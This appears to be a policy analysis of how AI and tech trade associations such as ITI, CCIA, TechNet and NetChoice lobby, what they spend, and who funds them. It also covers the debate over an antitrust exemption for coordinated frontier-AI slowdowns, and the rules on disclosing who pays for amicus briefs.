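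In late November CCIA was still concentrating on preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The associations had good reasons to keep quiet. Nvidia, an ITI member, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, while OpenAI and Google, also members, had publicly supported a slower pace. Many other members build products on frontier models and want better ones soon. ITI's members were therefore divided, as the Internet Association's had been on antitrust. The associations had also spent two years telling legislators that rules on catastrophic risk were premature or too broad, so they would have had trouble arguing that the same risks justified suspending competition law. Anthropic, which had led the public call for a slowdown, resigned from ITI the same month.

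### The arguments over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption say that competition creates the danger. Each developer may prefer that everyone slow down, yet keep going because it considers itself more careful than its rivals. An article in Lawfare cites a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each party expects to gain by defecting. The article also quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing wider deliberation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and that American policy can adapt without giving up its main principles.

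Another Lawfare article suggests copying the exemption in the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Both drafts borrow definitions from that law. But the exemption does not let competitors agree to hold back a product, so it is a good model for sharing vulnerabilities but a poor one for agreements to delay a product.

Opponents say the companies asking for a slowdown could profit from it even if it did nothing for safety, because a joint pause would let each of them spend less on training without losing customers to the others. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. One of the Chamber's experts warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

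The "moat" charge is less convincing. An exemption would let the leaders agree to slow down, but SpaceXAI, Meta or a Chinese developer could stay out of the agreement and use the time to catch up. The leaders would gain a moat only if the government also imposed costly rules on newcomers, or if everyone capable of catching up joined in. Ferguson's objection to asking for both regulation and an exemption is therefore more serious than the general moat charge.

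Most of the Chamber's experts favored a middle course, in which Congress leaves the law unchanged and the agencies explain how it applies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert stressed that answers must be prompt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, so they could do the same for AI safety. In February 2026, the agencies also asked for public comment on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, to replace the 2000 guidelines they had withdrawn. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, published a comment in which a former FTC general counsel welcomed the inquiry.

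Guidance would probably be enough for sharing vulnerabilities and developing common tests, which are likely to be legal already. The Forum has operated for more than a year without an exemption and says its procedures comply with antitrust law. Guidance would help much less with a joint delay. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter what it plans to do, but the letter cannot stop customers from suing, and customers brought the suit against the four developers. Another of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition, given the 1978 engineers' decision, but still preferred guidance to a statute because officials can correct guidance more easily when the technology changes.

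An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies from antitrust enforcement abroad. The European Commission could investigate a joint delay that affected European customers, as it did with the German carmakers.

Forum members must already be prepared to suspend a release, but each decides alone. An exemption under either of the two drafts would let them promise one another to stop at the same point, so each would have less reason to weaken its own threshold for fear of losing ground. Neither draft would require them to make that promise, publish it or keep it, so the exemption would create no legal safety duty.

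### Congress and the court since September

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. By early December, neither S. 5105 nor H.R. 9914 had become law, and no ruling in the subscribers' lawsuit had been reported.

An exemption would matter less under Schiff's newer licensing bill, the MONITOR Act. Companies that delayed their models on a regulator's order would be obeying the law, so they would not need an exemption for agreeing with one another. The new Congress may therefore find it easier to let the government delay a model than to let companies agree to delay one.

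## Who pays for the shared position and whose interests it serves

Anyone can look up a trade association's revenue and roughly what it lobbies on, but finding out which members paid for a position, or whether any objected, is much harder. For example, ITI's finances are public, but when Anthropic resigned over chip exports, outsiders learned of the disagreement from the press.

### ITI's tax return

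ITI took in $22.2 million in the year to November 2024 and spent $21 million, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*. Revenue has more than doubled since 2011. Members' dues supplied $17.3 million, or 78% of 2024 revenue, according to AssociationExecs' *Information Technology Industry Council*, a page in a commercial directory. Most of the rest came from fees, services and investments, and about $650,000 came from what the directory lists as "member directed" programs. Executive and staff pay made up 57% of spending, including $1.3 million for the chief executive, Jason Oxman.

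The returns list ITI's directors, who are unpaid, but not the companies they work for. The 2018 return lists Joel Kaplan as vice chair, presumably the executive who rejected the EU's Code of Practice on Meta's behalf in 2025. The returns for 2015 to 2024 list nine different chairs, though several may have come from the same few large companies.

ITI's dues are harder to trace, but at least one member publishes what it pays. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000 for ITI. An equal split of the dues among ITI's roughly 80 members would have been about $216,000 each, so Accenture, a consulting firm, paid slightly more than the average. An undated entry in AssociationExecs lists much lower rates: $3,000 to $6,000 for general members and $12,000 to $25,000 for contributors. Even if all 80 members had paid $25,000, ITI would have collected only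 $2 million, so most of its dues must come from companies paying far more than the listed rates.

Accenture also reports that $43,750 of its payment, or 17.5%, went to lobbying. Companies calculate this share because it is not tax-deductible. If the same share applied to every member, ITI spent about $3 million of its dues on lobbying that year. The tax definition of lobbying leaves out amicus briefs, research and most comments on proposed regulations, so the other $14 million also paid for a good deal of advocacy.

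### What a lobbying disclosure report shows

Organizations that employ lobbyists must file a disclosure report with Congress every quarter. The report lists their total lobbying spending, the subjects and often the bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists' names. It does not divide the spending by subject or give the organization's position on a bill. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, but their disclosure reports do not show this.

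The reports also leave out much of what associations do. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). At that rate it would spend about $1.8 million a year, or about a ninth of the $15.7 million in total expenses that AssociationExecs' *TechNet* lists for 2024. TechNet also lobbies state governments and goes to court. NetChoice reported only $60,000 for the same quarter, although it was suing several states.

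Lobbying law requires an association to name any organization that gives it more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or controlling its lobbying. But it does not have to name a member listed on its website, unless that member largely controls the lobbying. A large company can therefore help shape a campaign without appearing in the association's lobbying reports.

### What the companies spend themselves

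The table gives federal lobbying by five companies and two associations.

| Organization | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $3.6 million in the third quarter alone | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million in the third quarter alone | About $2.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
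| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | Not established | Not established | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | Not established | Not established | $60,000 |

The 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which summarizes a count by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns on money in politics. The third-quarter figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The company figures for the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's 2025 total come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year total of about $5 million, from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, minus its second-quarter spending. Meta's $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 was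 almost the same as a year earlier.

In 2025 Meta spent more on federal lobbying than ITI had collected from all sources in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less than Meta, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending more than quadrupled between 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on Washington lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to the *Financial Times* (Taffe, 2026, *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying*). Both figures come from the companies' disclosure reports, and each company's two quarterly amounts add up to the same total.

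Issue One's own total for the same half-year is much larger, at $41.8 million. It covers 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations, which together spent 10% more than a year earlier. A line under the headline dates the spending to April through June, but the text gives January through June. The text must be right, because Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already counted $20 million for the first quarter.

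That leaves about $21.8 million for the second quarter. The companies and associations that Issue One names account for $21.5 million of it, so the total almost certainly leaves out Amazon, which spent $4.4 million in the first quarter. TechNet and NetChoice together accounted for about 2% of the second-quarter total. ITI, BSA and CCIA do not appear in the breakdown, so the total is a poor measure of what the associations spend as a group.

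Lobbying totals often differ because people make different choices about what to count. Google reported $3.6 million for the second quarter of 2026, but Issue One counted $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, which also files through other subsidiaries. Fortune (2026) put Alphabet's first-quarter total at $4.1 million, compared with $2.9 million for Google alone.

The watchdog group POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice, since the firms report them separately and the companies' totals should already include them. The growth rate is probably more reliable than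 the dollar amount.

Outside lobbying firms earned a record $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The figure therefore leaves out the salaries of companies' own lobbyists.

These totals don't measure opposition to regulation. A campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls in the second quarter, and has supported stricter rules on both. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Taffe that companies were lobbying as much for policies that help them as against new laws. She thought the industry had done well in the second quarter despite failing to get Congress to override state laws,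 because little else had changed.

### Counting lobbyists

*Generative Influence*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 lobbyists in 2025 whose House disclosure reports mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, and about 90% of them had mentioned AI itself. The official list of issues has no category for AI, so the counts come from a search of the free-text descriptions in reports from 2020 through 2025.

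The total of 3,570 includes lobbyists who mentioned AI once while working mostly on taxes, so not all of them are AI specialists. It also leaves out lobbyists who described their work on data centers as "energy infrastructure". The comparison over time is more useful than the total, though some of the growth probably reflects lobbyists adding a fashionable term to work they were already doing.

Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because one person can work for several. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the 6,110 pairs in 2025. ITI and Google each had 45 AI lobbyists that year, while Amazon had 48, Meta 55 and Microsoft 63. Only the US Chamber of Commerce had more than Microsoft.

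The clients that lobbied on AI came from nearly every industry. A hospital that buys AI software may want different rules from a company that trains models, and an association with a broad membership, such as the Chamber, has to find a position that suits both.

### Who pays for an amicus brief

Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires an amicus brief in the federal appeals courts to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it, whether a party or its lawyer gave money intended to pay for it, and whether anyone else did. The brief must name any other contributors, except "the amicus curiae, its members, or its counsel".

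This exemption lets a member company that is not a party to the case pay for an association's entire brief without being named in it. The company's lawyers can also write the brief without disclosure, because the authorship rule covers only the parties' lawyers. A party's payment for a brief must be disclosed, but its ordinary dues do not count as paying for one. ITI therefore did not have to tell the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was a member. Amazon or Google could also have paid for the associations' briefs there without disclosure, though there is no evidence that either did.

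The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, sent the Supreme Court amendments to the rule in September 2025. They would have limited the exemption to members who had belonged for at least 12 months (Eid, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*). An association would have had to name any newer member that gave more than $100 toward a brief. A group less than a year old would have had to disclose only when it was created.

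The Conference's executive committee then raised concerns about naming new members. On March 10, 2026, Judges Allison Eid and James Dever, who chair the two committees responsible, told the Supreme Court that the committees were withdrawing the amendments. On April 16, Eid's committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement to name new members. It asked the committee above it to approve the rest in June without another public comment period. The Supreme Court must send rule changes to Congress by May 1 for them to take effect that December, so the current rule will remain in force until at least December 2027.

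Supporters of the dropped requirement wanted to close a loophole that lets a company hide its role by joining an existing group and immediately paying for a brief in the group's name. Opponents answered that members, including new ones, have a right to privacy, and that groups might stop filing briefs if they had to name members. Some groups also form in response to a particular case and might have to disclose many names. Eid's committee cited *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 decision that stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists.

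NAACP members risked their jobs and sometimes their lives, whereas a technology company that funds a brief risks much less. But the government's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials do retaliate against companies, so companies have some reason to fear being named. A 2009 federal appeals court decision offers some support for disclosure. The court upheld the lobbying rule on naming active members, even though the National Association of Manufacturers had argued that it would deter companies from taking part.

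One judge on Eid's committee also questioned how common the evasion was. That is a fair objection to a new burden, but nobody knows how common it is, partly because the current rule does not require associations to name these hidden funders.

Even the stricter version would have changed little in the AI cases. Amazon and Google have belonged to their main associations for years, so they would have kept the exemption. It would have mattered mainly for a company that joined shortly before a case, as frontier developers new to Washington might do. It would help judges more to require associations to name any member that pays a large share of a brief's cost, however long it has belonged. A judge who received briefs from three associations could then see whether the same two or three companies had paid for all of them.

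### What researchers have measured

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three coauthors interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies might capture policy, or bend it toward private interests. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, followed by advocacy. Their answers help identify possible channels of influence, but because they are impressions, they cannot establish how often companies succeed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 argument by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms. The campaign against California's SB 1047 fits this account, because the California Chamber of Commerce used companies' voluntary White House commitments as an argument against binding rules. But the companies made those commitments before the bill existed, so they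 may have had other reasons for making them.

Tran and colleagues tested a related idea, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They gathered public comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

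Businesses cited less evidence than every other type of commenter except individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association or coalition nearly seven, and a university between nine and ten. Associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate businesses did and government documents at 2.3 times the rate, but they cited research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies rely on informal sources such as websites, while their associations cite the legal sources.

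This is some of the best evidence of what associations add, because it compares them with companies like their members. It also weakens the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through superior information. But agencies can cite a comment without acting on it, and the study does not test whether any agency changed a rule in response. Tran and colleagues cite separate research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the rule's binding text. Companies can also make their technical case in private meetings, in testimony or through the press.

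The study may also understate how often associations rely on their own work. Only 7 of the 443 research works they cited were their own, but the method detects authorship better in research articles than in reports on websites. It could miss documents like CCIA's $600 billion estimate for federal preemption.

### Large payers, common ground and staff

The companies that pay the most can threaten to leave, but a single company's threat probably carries little weight at ITI. Accenture supplied 1.4% of the dues, and even a company paying $1 million, the top rate at the Internet Association, would supply less than 6%. ITI's net assets of $14.2 million equaled about eight months of spending. If Anthropic paid dues at a rate close to Accenture's, ITI could easily manage without them.

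A group of large members would be much more powerful. Ten companies paying $1 million each would supply more than half of ITI's dues, but ITI does not publish how many pay that much. AssociationExecs lists "supplemental dues" among TechNet's sources of revenue, which suggests that some members pay extra. The entry does not include their names or what they get for the money.

The companies' own spending suggests that they use associations mostly for requests they share. Meta can reach a senator without ITI, and any company with its own lobbyists can make a contentious request directly instead of through an association. In the first quarter of 2026, while four associations were avoiding the subject of Anthropic's restrictions in court, Anthropic's lobbyists were discussing "acceptable use policy" with lawmakers, according to Axios.

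Associations also tend to grow where their members' interests overlap. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagree about much else but both need electricity and building permits. A newer group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, brings together Google, Meta and Microsoft with ExxonMobil and Duke Energy, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

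ITI took a position on chips without every member's agreement, and NetChoice did the same on app stores. To take a position, the associations need the support of most large members, or at least no organized opposition.

Association staff have some power because they write the drafts, and most companies will not fight over wording. Specialist staff supply the sort of legal sources that Tran and colleagues found in associations' comments. Staff also have interests that members may not share. For example, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet defended NetChoice's right to sue partly because a loss would have threatened their own litigation work.

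ITI's board seems to trust its staff. Oxman's pay rose 27%, from $1.05 million in the 2021 return to $1.34 million in the 2024 return, while the association's revenue rose 7%. The directors are unlikely to have accepted that if they thought he was pursuing his own agenda. Staff probably have more freedom at NetChoice, whose free-speech principles attract companies that already agree with them, and at Chamber of Progress, which says its corporate partners have no vote.

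Of the three explanations, common ground among the large members fits ITI best. It is consistent with the diluted dues, the rotating chairs and the companies' separate lobbying on divisive subjects. But the public data cannot fully distinguish it from control by large payers, because a position that suits every large member looks the same whether those members demanded it or the staff guessed what they would accept. Records of members' votes or of drafts the board rejected would help settle the question, but associations keep both private.

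### Do small companies benefit too?

Associations often say they represent small companies as well as large ones, and on many subjects the claim is reasonable. A startup cannot match Anthropic's $2 million a quarter, but at the rates in the undated AssociationExecs entry, a small firm could join ITI for a few thousand dollars and support positions the association spends millions to promote. Fair use for AI training and a single national rule may even help startups more than they help Google, which can afford licenses and lawyers.

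Small companies do less well when a rule can shift costs between them and larger rivals. In 2025, for example, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for SB 53 to be extended to risky models from smaller companies.

Seats on governing bodies are weak evidence that small firms have influence. Box and Etsy, the smaller firms on TechNet's Executive Council, are established public companies. Engine works only for startups, so it does not have to balance their interests against those of Google or Microsoft in the same way. It still filed on the same side as CCIA and TechNet in the Bartz case, which suggests that startups and large companies agree on copyright lawsuits. On rules that set different duties for large and small developers, an association that depends on large companies for most of its dues is a less reliable guide to what startups want.
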